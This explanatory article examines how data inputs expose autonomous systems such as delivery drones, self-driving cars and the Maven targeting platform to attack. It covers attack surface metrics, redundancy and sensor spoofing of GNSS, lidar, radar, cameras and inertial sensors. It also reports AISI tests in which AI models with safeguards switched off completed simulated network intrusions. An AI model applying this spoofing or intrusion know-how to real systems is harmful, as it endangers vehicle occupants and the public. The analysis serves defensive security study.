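# How data inputs expose autonomous systems to cyber attack

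## What attack surfaces and data pipelines are

An autonomous system is a machine or program that uses the data it takes in to choose at least some of its own actions. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and software agents that book travel. Someone who can change the data may be able to change the system's actions without breaking into the computer. The system's data pipeline is the chain of steps that collects, carries, cleans, combines and interprets data before the system acts on it. Its attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can send data into the system, take data out of it or otherwise act on it.

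A delivery drone, for example, relies on data from many sources. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, Amazon's MK30 carries up to 5 pounds at up to 73 mph, serves addresses within about 7.5 miles, and can pick its own emergency landing spot by scanning the ground. A drone of this kind takes in radio signals from navigation satellites (GNSS, such as GPS) and images from its cameras. It carries a map of buildings and forbidden areas, and it receives weather data from a supplier and messages from its operator, such as an address or an order to turn back. It also depends on a trained model, the file of learned numbers it uses to recognize objects, and on software updates that replace parts of its code.

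The operator writes very little of this itself, and some of it goes out of date within hours. In October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00 in the morning and that the first drone struck it at 9:49. A map drawn the day before could not have shown the crane, though the preliminary findings do not establish a cause.

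### From camera to motor

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes an architecture that cars, ground robots and drones share. It has five parts: perception, localization, prediction, planning and control. Sensors feed the first two, and data from a single camera frame can pass through all five.

The camera turns light into an array of numbers. Localization software estimates where the drone is by comparing the frame with the previous one, calculating how far the ground has shifted, and combining the result with the satellite position and with readings of acceleration and rotation. Perception software searches the same frame for objects, such as another drone, and uses the position estimate to place them on the map. Prediction software projects the other drone's motion a few seconds ahead, and the planner picks waypoints and a path that keeps clear of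 it. The control stage then converts the path into commands for velocity, attitude and thrust, as *α³-SecBench* (2026) describes for drones run by language models. Real designs differ in how much of this they include. Zhang and colleagues find full tracking and motion prediction mainly in self-driving cars, while drones more often plan a path and steer around obstacles as they appear.

The last steps run too fast for a person to check each reading. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, the low-level controllers run 400 times a second and the path-following controllers run 100 to 250 times a second. At the MK30's top cruising speed, an aircraft would travel about 8 centimetres between two low-level corrections. Each stage also relies mostly on the output of the previous stage. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 paper on vehicle design, warns that one compromised sensor can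 mislead the decision-making modules. But according to Zhang and colleagues, a sensor error does harm only if it survives the merging of sensor data and the later stages.

Faulty lidar readings caused two Amazon MK30 drones to crash at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024, with no attacker involved. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light, and their faulty readings led the software to register a landing and stop the propellers, as it should on the ground. One drone cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet, and the second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

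The reason for the bad readings is in dispute. Bloomberg reported that a software update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse, and DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) gives the same account. FLYING reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found in its final report that there was no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's probable cause statement, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, mentions only an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

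A second loop runs over weeks or months. The drones record their flights, the company collects the recordings, people or programs clean and label them, and engineers train the next model on the result. The new model then goes out to the fleet as an update. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the exposure of a vehicle's vision system into data, model and input surfaces, spread over the system's whole life. An attacker who gets a false record into the training set can affect every drone that later runs the model, whereas a false camera image affects one flight.

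### Measuring the surface

Attempts to measure attack surfaces began with operating systems. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing wanted to know whether a new release of Windows was more secure than the last. They counted opportunities for attack rather than bugs, because a bug count leaves out any bug that nobody has found. They identified 20 kinds of opportunity, from open network sockets to enabled guest accounts, and gave each a weight. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 in its default configuration and 395.4 with the measures on a security checklist in place.

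The list of 20 was specific to Windows and rested on experience. Manadhata and Wing, in *An Attack Surface Metric*, set out a general rule for deciding what to count, and Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, worked it through in detail. They count these resources:

- **Entry points** are the methods (routines in the program) that receive data from outside. A routine that reads a file or a network message is a direct entry point, and one that gets the same data from another routine is an indirect entry point.
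- **Exit points** are the methods that send data out.
- **Channels** are the connections through which an outsider reaches the system, such as a network socket.
- **Untrusted data items** are lasting items, such as files, that the system reads or writes and an attacker may be able to reach too.

Each resource's ratio is then its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, damage potential depends on privilege, meaning how much of the machine the method is allowed to control, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Adding the ratios within each type of resource gives three totals, one for methods (entry and exit points together), one for channels and one for data items.

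Manadhata and colleagues tried this on two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. Courier had 56 entry and exit points that ran with full control of the machine and required no login. With privilege scored at 5 and access at 1, these add 56 × 5/1 = 280 to Courier's total for methods. The published total is 522.00, although the published terms add up to about 473.67. Either figure exceeds the 383.60 for Cyrus. But Cyrus has the larger total for channels, 3.25 against 2.25, so the safer choice depends on which exposure worries the buyer more.

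The same calculation works for the drone, with invented weights. Privilege is 5 for code that can command the motors or replace other software, and 3 for code that only feeds the planner or reports to the operator. Effort is 1 if no login is required, 3 if the attacker needs an account with the operator or a supplier, and 5 if the attacker needs the key that signs updates. Every channel and file has a damage potential of 1. The drone starts without weather data, and then the engineers add a commercial forecast.

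| | Before the forecast | Total | The forecast adds | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | satellite reader 5/1, camera reader 5/1, operator-message reader 5/3, update installer 5/5, map loader 3/3, status sender 3/3 | 14.67 | forecast reader 3/3, request sender 3/3 | 16.67 |
| Channels | satellite band 1/1, camera view 1/1, operator link 1/3 | 2.33 | supplier connection 1/3 | 2.67 |
| Data items | map file 1/3, model file 1/5, settings file 1/5 | 0.73 | saved forecast 1/3 | 1.07 |

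All three totals rise, as they always do when a system gains an input and loses nothing. How much they rise depends on judgement. If the supplier accepts readings from amateur weather stations that anyone can register, the effort value for the forecast reader drops from 3 to 1 and its ratio rises from 1 to 3. Manadhata and colleagues had the same difficulty when comparing two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. ProFTPD's score for methods was lower than Wu-FTPD's under one set of weights (349.7 against 444.6) but higher under another (1785.3 against 1672.1). Howard and colleagues had already advised against reading much into a single summed number, and preferred to compare configurations of one system kind by kind, as we can with the drone before and after it gains its forecast.

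The table also omits indirect entry points, such as the planner and the motor controller, which both work on numbers derived from the camera. Manadhata and colleagues found no tool that could trace indirect entry points automatically. They counted some for the mail servers and none for the file-transfer servers, and they call their results under-approximations. Such omissions are probably larger in a system built as one long pipeline, because nearly every stage handles outside data indirectly.

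### Well-formed data that is false

A more fundamental limit of the metric is its definition of an attack. Howard and colleagues model an attack as a sequence of actions, at least one of which involves a vulnerability. They define a vulnerability as a gap between what the system does and what its designers intended. In their example, a program that displays web pages fails to check whether an embedded object is longer than 512 bytes, and an attacker uses an overlong object to run his own code.

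Now suppose the drone receives a forecast of calm air over a ridge where a gale is blowing. The file has the right length and every field holds a plausible number. The forecast reader and the planner both work as their programmers intended, so the planner chooses the short route over the ridge and the drone flies into the gale. Because the software's actual behaviour matches its intended behaviour, this does not qualify as an attack under the formal model.

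The metric does not reflect how heavily the planner relies on the forecast, even if relying on an unchecked forecast is itself a weakness. Howard and colleagues do start from a broader definition, under which a vulnerability may lie in design as well as in implementation or operation. Manadhata and colleagues would count the forecast reader as an entry point whether or not it has a bug, and then weight it by privilege, which measures what an intruder could do after taking over that code. Privilege is a poor guide to what the aircraft will do when the code works properly and the forecast is false. In the table, the forecast reader and the update installer both score 1.

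The evidence for the metric has the same slant. Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators, of whom 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. They also drew 202 observations from Microsoft security bulletins, of which all 202 mentioned methods, 170 mentioned channels and 108 mentioned data items. These results support the choice of what to count in ordinary software reasonably well, but security bulletins describe flaws in products, so a false weather report would never appear in one. The metric is still useful here for listing the ways an attacker could get in.

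### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers classify harm to data by whether it violates confidentiality, availability or integrity, and Gupta and Passerone use the same categories for vehicle vision. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. A thief who copies customers' addresses from the drone's delivery records violates it. Availability means that the data and the system are there when needed. A jammer that drowns out the satellite signals violates it. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered or fabricated the data. An attacker violates it by sending false satellite signals that make the drone compute a position a kilometre from the true one.

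The headings overlap in practice. Gupta and Passerone analyse eight types of attack, several of which mainly extract information. These include model extraction (copying a trained model) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training set). A stolen model can then help an attacker design images that fool it.

Integrity is the main concern when an attacker wants to steer a system through its inputs. Missing data is often easy to detect, and designers can prepare for it. The MK30, for example, starts an emergency landing when it meets unexpected obstacles or, in rare cases, when several of its systems fail. A false reading in the right format may not trigger this response. In the Pendleton crashes, faulty readings led the software to stop the propellers.

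For sensors and public data, integrity has to cover false data entering at the source as well as tampering in transit. A forecast can reach the drone exactly as the supplier sent it and still be wrong, because someone gave the supplier a false reading.

### Trust boundaries and the trusted computing base

A trust boundary is a point where data from a source the designer does not control enters a part of the system that relies on that data. The drone's connection to the weather supplier is an obvious example. The camera lens and satellite antenna are also trust boundaries because, even though the operator owns them, outsiders can affect what they receive. Anyone can put an object or a printed pattern in front of the camera, for instance. The slower loop has a trust boundary where outside recordings or a downloaded model enter the company's training process. A diagram that marks only network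 connections as boundaries will miss most of these.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. "Trusted" means that the system's security relies on a part, whether or not that part is trustworthy. In the drone, the base would include the processor, the core of the operating system, the code that checks signatures on updates, and the motor controller. Designers try to keep the base small because less code is easier to test thoroughly. They would want to keep the forecast reader outside it, so that a bug in the reader could spoil a route but not bring down the aircraft.

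How the rest of the system uses the forecast reader's output determines whether the drone's safety depends on that reader. If the planner uses the drone's own measurements to reject any route that would exceed its wind limits, a false forecast wastes time and battery charge. If the planner accepts whatever route looks best according to the forecast, the safety of the flight depends on the supplier and everyone who can write to the supplier's database, even though none of their code runs on the drone.

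## Why more inputs and more automation raise exposure

Security engineers protect computers partly by removing unneeded functions, limiting what each user may change, closing input channels and sometimes keeping the machine off every network. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, argue that designers of autonomous systems may be unable to use these protections, because a system that behaves in complex ways needs many functions and many inputs, some of them from networks.

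Avin and Amadae wrote about nuclear forces for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but their reasoning also applies to the delivery drone. Its engineers could remove the weather forecast and lose some efficiency, but without the camera the drone could no longer pick an emergency landing spot.

The argument applies to complex behaviour, such as perception that resembles a person's or an animal's. A lift that levels itself at each floor is also automated, but it needs only a few sensors inside a closed shaft. Avin and Amadae say only that the usual practices "may not be viable" and offer no measurements, so their chapter gives a reason to expect wider attack surfaces but no estimate of how much wider.

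In 2019, Avin and Amadae argued that machine learning makes autonomous systems harder to secure, because engineers cannot inspect what a model has learned from data as thoroughly as they can inspect rules written by a person. Attackers can also craft adversarial examples, which are inputs that reliably make a trained model misbehave. Avin and Amadae knew of no robust remedy at the time.

Avin and Amadae expect much of the new exposure at the edges of nuclear command systems. The core computers get close scrutiny, and there is some reluctance to put machine learning into them. Machine learning is more likely to enter through satellites that relay images, simulators that planners use to test strategies, or the networks that bring news to officials. Avin and Amadae admit that it is hard to show how one such compromise would lead to an unauthorized launch. This is a gap in their argument, because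 an extra entry point does little harm if later stages reject what comes through it.

### Four causes of growth

When an organization automates, it tends to connect more data sources and add more processing steps. Fewer people look at the data before the system uses it, and the organization comes to depend on suppliers that serve many other systems. The Maven Smart System, a US military platform for intelligence and targeting built by Palantir, shows all four changes.

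Project Maven began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. The platform now takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. That count comes from public demonstrations by Palantir, which sells the platform, and it doesn't show how many sources feed any one decision. Breaking Defense (2025) lists social media posts among the inputs, so some of the material comes from people the Pentagon has never vetted.

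The number of users has grown as well. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the figure above 100,000 in September 2026. Some users are also sources, because they write to the system. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. The Corps' new licence also covers any applicable network, whereas the old one covered only the military's secret-level network.

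Exposure to falsified data depends more on the number of sources than on the volume of data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, or NGA (2025), describes an unclassified store of 1.4 million licensed images, nearly 200 terabytes in all, from seven named sources. An attacker who wants to falsify those images could target any of the seven sources or the store itself, and those targets would stay the same if one satellite company doubled its output. With social media, however, every new account is another person who can write to the system. Ed Vasko of Boise State University told a US Air Force conference that the sheer volume of collected data makes up the biggest attack surface, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. His claim fits open sources better than it fits purchased imagery.

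Processing steps also add exposure, because they can bring in new data sources and discard warning signs. In Maven, computer vision software finds and classifies objects in images, and a later program proposes which weapons to assign to each target. Adding the vision software brought in a large new data source, the millions of labelled images used to train it. If a detector passes on only the word "tank" and a confidence score, the next program never receives the odd shadow that might have made an analyst suspicious.

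Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Retiring those systems presumably removed some logins and connections that an attacker could have used. But Stanley also wants a "golden thread" that runs from sensor data through to decisions (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*), and an early error can travel further through a longer connected chain.

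Targeting can now take far fewer people. The US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which became the benchmark for efficiency, had 2,000 people. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has since matched its performance with 20, according to Breaking Defense. The NGA's director said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided those recommendations among themselves, they would have 72 seconds to vet each one.

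Actual use has been slower. Terrill reports that defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Neither rate measures how carefully anyone checked the underlying data, and separate evidence covers how well human reviewers catch errors.

Finally, many forces now share one supplier. Every US combatant command has Maven, and NATO (2026) reports that its own version reached full technical operational capability in June. A flaw in software common to both could affect many headquarters at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent systems. Data suppliers create the same risk, since two agencies may each confirm the other's report without noticing that both relied on the same company's picture. Avin and Amadae describe a state deliberately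 becoming an upstream supplier of components for its adversary's military.

### How the system combines its sources

Avin and Amadae warn about input channels, but they also recommend adding inputs for nuclear surveillance, in the form of redundant sensors that observe different physical phenomena. Simple probability explains why both pieces of advice can be right.

Suppose one false source is enough to mislead a system, as with a drone that turns back whenever any of its feeds reports a hazard. If an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting each source, independently of the others, the risk that the system is misled is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, with ten sources. With 100 sources, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63.4%.

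Now suppose the system has five sources and accepts a report only if at least three agree. The attacker must corrupt three, four or five of them and make them tell the same false story. Even if the false stories always match, the probability is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985,

or about 0.001%. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three or four sources out of five. A system that relied on just one of these sources would face a risk of 1%, about a thousand times higher.

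This result holds only if the sources are corrupted independently. Suppose all five buy their data from one supplier, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of corrupting that supplier and therefore all five sources. The total risk is then about 0.101%, and the supplier accounts for 99% of it. Going from five sources to nine, with five required to agree, would cut the risk from independent corruption to about one in 80 million. The total risk would still be 0.1%, because corrupting the supplier would still be enough.

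Stricter agreement also makes the system easier to stop. If all five sources must agree, an attacker needs all five to steer the system, which has a probability of one in ten billion. But a single false source is enough to stop the system from acting, and the probability of at least one among five is 4.9%. The stricter rule lowers the risk to integrity but raises the risk to availability, which may suit a drone that can land safely and wait but would not suit one that has to keep flying.

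A real attacker who knows the voting rule will target the three weakest sources or look for a common supplier, rather than pick sources at random. Five receivers that use the same satellites may amount to one source. Estimating a position when some sensor readings may be false also takes more than a vote. Still, more data can raise or lower the risk, depending on how the system combines the data and whether its sources can fail together.

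### Cheaper attacks on the same surface

The 1% in these examples can change. Avin and Amadae point out that no computer system is perfectly secure. Protection works by making attacks take too many resources or carry too much risk to be worth trying. If automation reduces the resources needed, a system can go from "effectively secure" to "effectively insecure" without any change to its design. The attack surface metric of Manadhata and colleagues would not reflect this change, because an attacker still needs the same access rights, even if they are easier to obtain.

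The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how quickly AI is improving at autonomous hacking. Its May 2026 report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, uses a set of self-contained hacking tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growth of about 5.9-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold.

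Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but by how much could not be measured on this test. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In spring 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out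 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At those prices, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 23 runs with GPT-6 Astra or 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Those prices come from conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and Windows protections for stored credentials were off. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI says that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack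 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Both points seem fair, so $168 is a poor estimate of the cost of breaking into a real company with a security team.

Safeguards on AI models may not keep attacks expensive for long. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, because they trail the leading models by four to six months. A developer cannot enforce safeguards on a model that runs on someone else's computer. AI-assisted attacks may already be increasing outside the laboratory. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may be because victims have become better at recognizing such attacks or quicker to report them.

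All these tests involve breaking into computers, so they say little about how easily someone could spoof a satellite signal or put a misleading object in front of a camera. They are more relevant to data stored on a supplier's network. A weather or mapping company may run an ordinary office network, and an intruder who controls it could change a record that customers receive through the proper channel. An attacker may be willing to spend a few hundred dollars to break into a small supplier that was never worth weeks of a skilled team's time.

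The table shows what happens if cheaper attacks triple the chance of corrupting each source, from 1% to 3%, and the chance of corrupting the shared supplier, from 0.1% to 0.3%. The numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

| What the attacker needs | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 10 sources | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| Any one of 100 sources | 63.4% | 95.2% |
| Three of five independent sources | 0.001% | 0.026% |
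| Three of five sources, or their shared supplier | 0.101% | 0.326% |

A system is still by far the hardest target when an attacker must compromise three of its five independent sources, but the risk grows 26-fold because each of those three compromises has become three times as likely. The sources may also become less independent. If several suppliers run the same software, an attacker who uses a model to find one new flaw in it could compromise all of them.

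Haigh mainly advises reducing the opportunities open to any capable attacker by taking systems off the internet if they don't need it, keeping track of what remains exposed and fixing vulnerabilities within hours. Avin and Amadae say autonomy makes this difficult. For example, a drone's camera has to take in images of the street, so it can't be closed off from outsiders the way an office server can be put behind a private network.

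### The case for automation

Automation also removes some weaknesses. Avin and Amadae count people as part of the attack surface, including military staff, contractors and the officials who set budgets. In one of their scenarios, a hostile state profiles decision-makers and tests messages on them until it finds what works. When an organization automates a manual step, it removes a person whom an attacker could deceive or bribe, and who might make mistakes such as mistyping a coordinate.

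The volume of data is an even better argument for automated checks. Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, officials say. At two minutes a page, reading all of it would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Twenty analysts could read 4,800 pages, or 0.08% of the total. If they chose pages at random and spotted 90% of the false ones they read, they would find about 0.07% of all the false pages. A program that read everything would find far more, even if it spotted only 30% of the false pages. Unless the military decides to collect less, most of this material will realistically get an automated check or none.

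Avin and Amadae accept part of this. They want to keep autonomy and machine learning out of nuclear decision procedures, but they allow machine learning for monitoring supply chains, infrastructure and conventional surveillance systems. This distinction is sensible because a program that acts on a false report can do damage directly. If a monitoring program misses the report, the system is usually no worse off than it was without the program, as long as people haven't become less careful because of it. But a monitor still has to read outside data, so a bug in it gives attackers another way in.

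AI also helps defenders find flaws in their own software, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances with recent models. Finding these flaws would help protect the weather supplier's database from an intruder, but not from a false reading sent in by an amateur weather station.

The case for automated checking relies on the 30% figure, which is an average over false pages in general, but an attacker who can test pages against a copy of the program will send only those that pass. The program will detect none of these, and every installation running the same version will accept them too. Human reviewers make many mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one. The 20 analysts would therefore do more good checking the few reports that could trigger a strike than reading a random sample.

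## False sensor signals and how their errors reach the controls

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as light, radio waves or acceleration, into numbers. Anyone who can produce the same quantity near the sensor can change those numbers without touching the vehicle's software. Engineers call this spoofing when the false signal imitates a real one and the receiver accepts it.

Encryption inside the vehicle does not stop false sensor signals. It protects data travelling from the sensor to the computer, but a false signal enters the sensor before the sensor digitizes it.

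### Why sensors accept false signals

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long signals from at least four satellites took to arrive. It multiplies each travel time by the speed of light to get a distance, then calculates its position from the distances. A signal that arrives one microsecond late adds 300 metres to one of those distances. Most civil signals follow a published format and carry no proof of who sent them, so the receiver cannot distinguish a well-made imitation from a satellite's own signal. Authenticated signals carry a digital signature that helps receivers detect some imitations.

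Real satellite signals are also very weak. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) compares their strength to a couple of light bulbs more than 20,000 kilometres away. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away would need only (20/20,000)², or a millionth, of the satellite's power for its signal to arrive equally strong, if both radiated evenly in all directions.

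Blocking the real signal takes little more than transmission power, but replacing it convincingly is harder. According to Zhang and colleagues, the forged signals must match the real ones in frequency, phase and timing. In a "carry-off" attack, the forged signals gradually overpower the real ones, then draw the calculated position away from the true one. Even so, noise and incomplete knowledge of the receiver often limit the attacker's precision to metres.

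Lidar measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to reach an object and return. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the object 30 metres away. The detector registers any light of the right wavelength that arrives while it is active, so pulses from another laser can add points where there is nothing or mask the points from a real object. An attacker can usually reach only a narrow part of the lidar's view and add a limited number of points. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognizable pattern, but researchers have found ways to attack some of these too.

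Radar locates objects from the echoes of radio waves and measures their speed from the change in the echo's frequency. A transmitter that imitates the radar's waveform can create a false object or make a real one appear to move. Jamming can hide an object if the signal is strong enough to saturate the receiver. Some attacks use no transmitter, only a specially structured tag that changes the echo of the radar's own signal.

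With cameras, the hardware usually works correctly, and the error arises in the model that interprets the image. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch on a car's bonnet that stopped a detector from finding the car. In another experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the software read it as 80 km/h. Because many cameras record an image row by row, flickering LEDs can leave stripes in the image that people looking at the same sign do not see. Reflective patches can be inconspicuous by day but change how a sign looks under headlights at night. A different weakness is that some models treat words written on signs as commands.

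Sound can disturb the accelerometers and gyroscopes that measure a vehicle's motion. Their electronics calculate acceleration or rotation from the movement of tiny structures inside the chip. Sound at a structure's resonant frequency makes it vibrate, and the chip's output then looks like real motion. Drones are especially exposed because their flight controllers use these readings continuously to stay stable. But the attacker generally has to be close to the chip and well aligned with it, and background noise, shielding and the way the chip is mounted weaken the effect.

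An attacker can also change the scene without tampering with the sensors. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which someone places cardboard or a 3D-printed shape near the road, or drives a real car along a path that misleads the software predicting where that car will go. Even an accurate sensor would supply the data the attacker wanted.

### A graph of errors

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers, mostly from 2015 to 2025, to work out when a sensor error persists long enough to change what a vehicle does. They present their analysis as a System Error Propagation Graph, in which each node is an event and each arrow is labelled with a condition under which one event leads to the next.

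The graph is a directed hypergraph G = (V, T), where V is the set of nodes and T is the set of transitions. In a hypergraph, one transition can join several nodes to several others, so the graph can represent an attack that works only if the camera and the lidar both make an error.

Nodes come in three types. Attack nodes are ways into the system, such as a printed patch or a spoofed lidar pulse. Error nodes are mistakes inside it, such as a detected object that does not exist. Impact nodes are physical results, such as a collision, hard braking or leaving the road. Every node has an identifier, a type and a set of attributes.

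| Attribute | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Low, medium, high | How closely the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | Low, medium, high | Whether the error lasts one frame, appears in several frames unreliably, or appears in every frame |
| Intensity | Low, medium, high | How far the error exceeds an ordinary fault |
| Dynamic target | True, false | Whether the victim vehicle is moving |
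| Dynamic impact | True, false | Whether the false value changes over time |
| Distance from impact to target | Close, medium, far | How near the false object or other effect is to the victim |

A transition has an identifier and a condition. The condition may be a true-or-false test on the attributes or a plain-language note such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion". Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, so this condition requires the lidar's error to outweigh the other sensors' readings.

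Zhang and colleagues also wrote rules for building the graphs. By default, an error keeps its attributes as it moves downstream, but some conditions lower them. For instance, if the attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, continuity cannot exceed medium. If real-world factors outside the attacker's control reduce accuracy, precision cannot exceed medium.

Later stages can raise the attributes again. Tracking software, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, can raise continuity from medium to high. Prediction software can turn a medium-distance error into a close one by projecting the object's motion forward. An error needs medium continuity to enter tracking and high continuity to enter prediction, and the false value must change over time in both cases. The error can cause braking or a collision only if it is close and the victim is moving.

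Errors from satellite spoofing can reach the controls in a few steps. False signals give the vehicle a wrong satellite-based position. If that position dominates the fused estimate, the localization software misplaces the vehicle, which may then choose the wrong route or steer off the road.

### The ghost vehicle

Zhang and colleagues analyze an attack in which spoofed lidar pulses make a self-driving car detect another car that isn't there and brake hard to avoid it. Two paths through the graph lead to that result.

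| Stage | Direct path | Path through tracking and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar detection | A false car at close range | A false moving car at medium range |
| Sensor fusion | The lidar's error outweighs the camera's image | The lidar's error outweighs the camera's image |
| Tracking | Not needed | Continuity rises from medium to high |
| Prediction | Not needed | The false car's predicted position comes close |
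| Planning | The planner reacts to a car already in the way | The planner reacts to a collision it expects |

The direct path usually fails at the first step because creating a false object less than 5 metres away remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. A nearby car returns a dense and detailed set of lidar points, which the attacker would have to reproduce with a limited number of false ones. A false car at medium range is easier to create, but without prediction the planner would not brake hard for it.

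The tracker helps by filling in missing frames. Suppose the attack succeeds in 80% of frames, independently each time. The probability of success in six frames in a row is 0.8⁶, or 26%. But if the tracker keeps following an object that appears in at least four of the six frames, the probability is

15 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.90.

Designers make trackers tolerant for a good reason, which is that real cars also vanish from a detector's output for a frame or two.

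Prediction then shortens the distance. Say the victim is driving at 15 metres per second, and the false car appears 30 metres ahead, moving in the same direction at 5 metres per second. Three seconds later, the victim would have travelled 45 metres and the false car 15 metres, so both would be in the same place. A planner that looks three seconds ahead would brake now, although the lidar has never shown anything closer than 30 metres. (These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the graph.)

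Zhang and colleagues consider this path more feasible because existing equipment can already sustain a moving false object over several frames. They are more cautious in their general findings, where they say that attacks through tracking and prediction demand high precision and continuity. The ghost-vehicle case is an analysis of published results, and they do not report making a car brake this way on a road. The case gives engineers a good reason to test the longer path, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could use it in traffic.

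### What stops an attack from causing harm

The most obvious obstacle to an attack on one sensor is the vehicle's other sensors. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the pedestrian. Some attacks mislead a camera and a lidar together, but Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combined sensors. For the other 55, a high success rate is little evidence that the attack would work on a vehicle with both sensors.

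Attackers also have less information than researchers assume in many experiments. They seldom know the vehicle's exact sensors, software and state, and weather, lighting and movement alter the signal that reaches the sensor. One published attack uses satellite spoofing to distort lidar data in vehicles that use their position to correct lidar readings for motion. To calculate the right false signal, the attacker would need the victim's lidar image, which someone at the roadside is unlikely to have.

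Vehicles use filters that average out brief faults, so a false reading in one frame often has no effect. In an earlier experiment on prediction software, Qingzhao Zhang and others found it much harder to keep up an error for six frames than for one. Attackers who spoof satellite signals face the same difficulty, because they have to start with small errors and increase them slowly to get past the filter.

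Real driving software has further safeguards that simplified test systems leave out. Lou and colleagues placed objects around a parked car and caused prediction errors that led to needless hard braking. The attack would probably fail at the prediction stage in Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, because Apollo does not predict the motion of stationary objects. Apollo also relies on its neural network for prediction only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Its designers added these features to cope with noisy data, and the security benefit was a side effect.

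Some errors matter only in certain situations. Missing a stop sign is dangerous at a busy junction but may have no effect on an empty road. A delay in detecting another car matters more when the two cars are approaching each other quickly.

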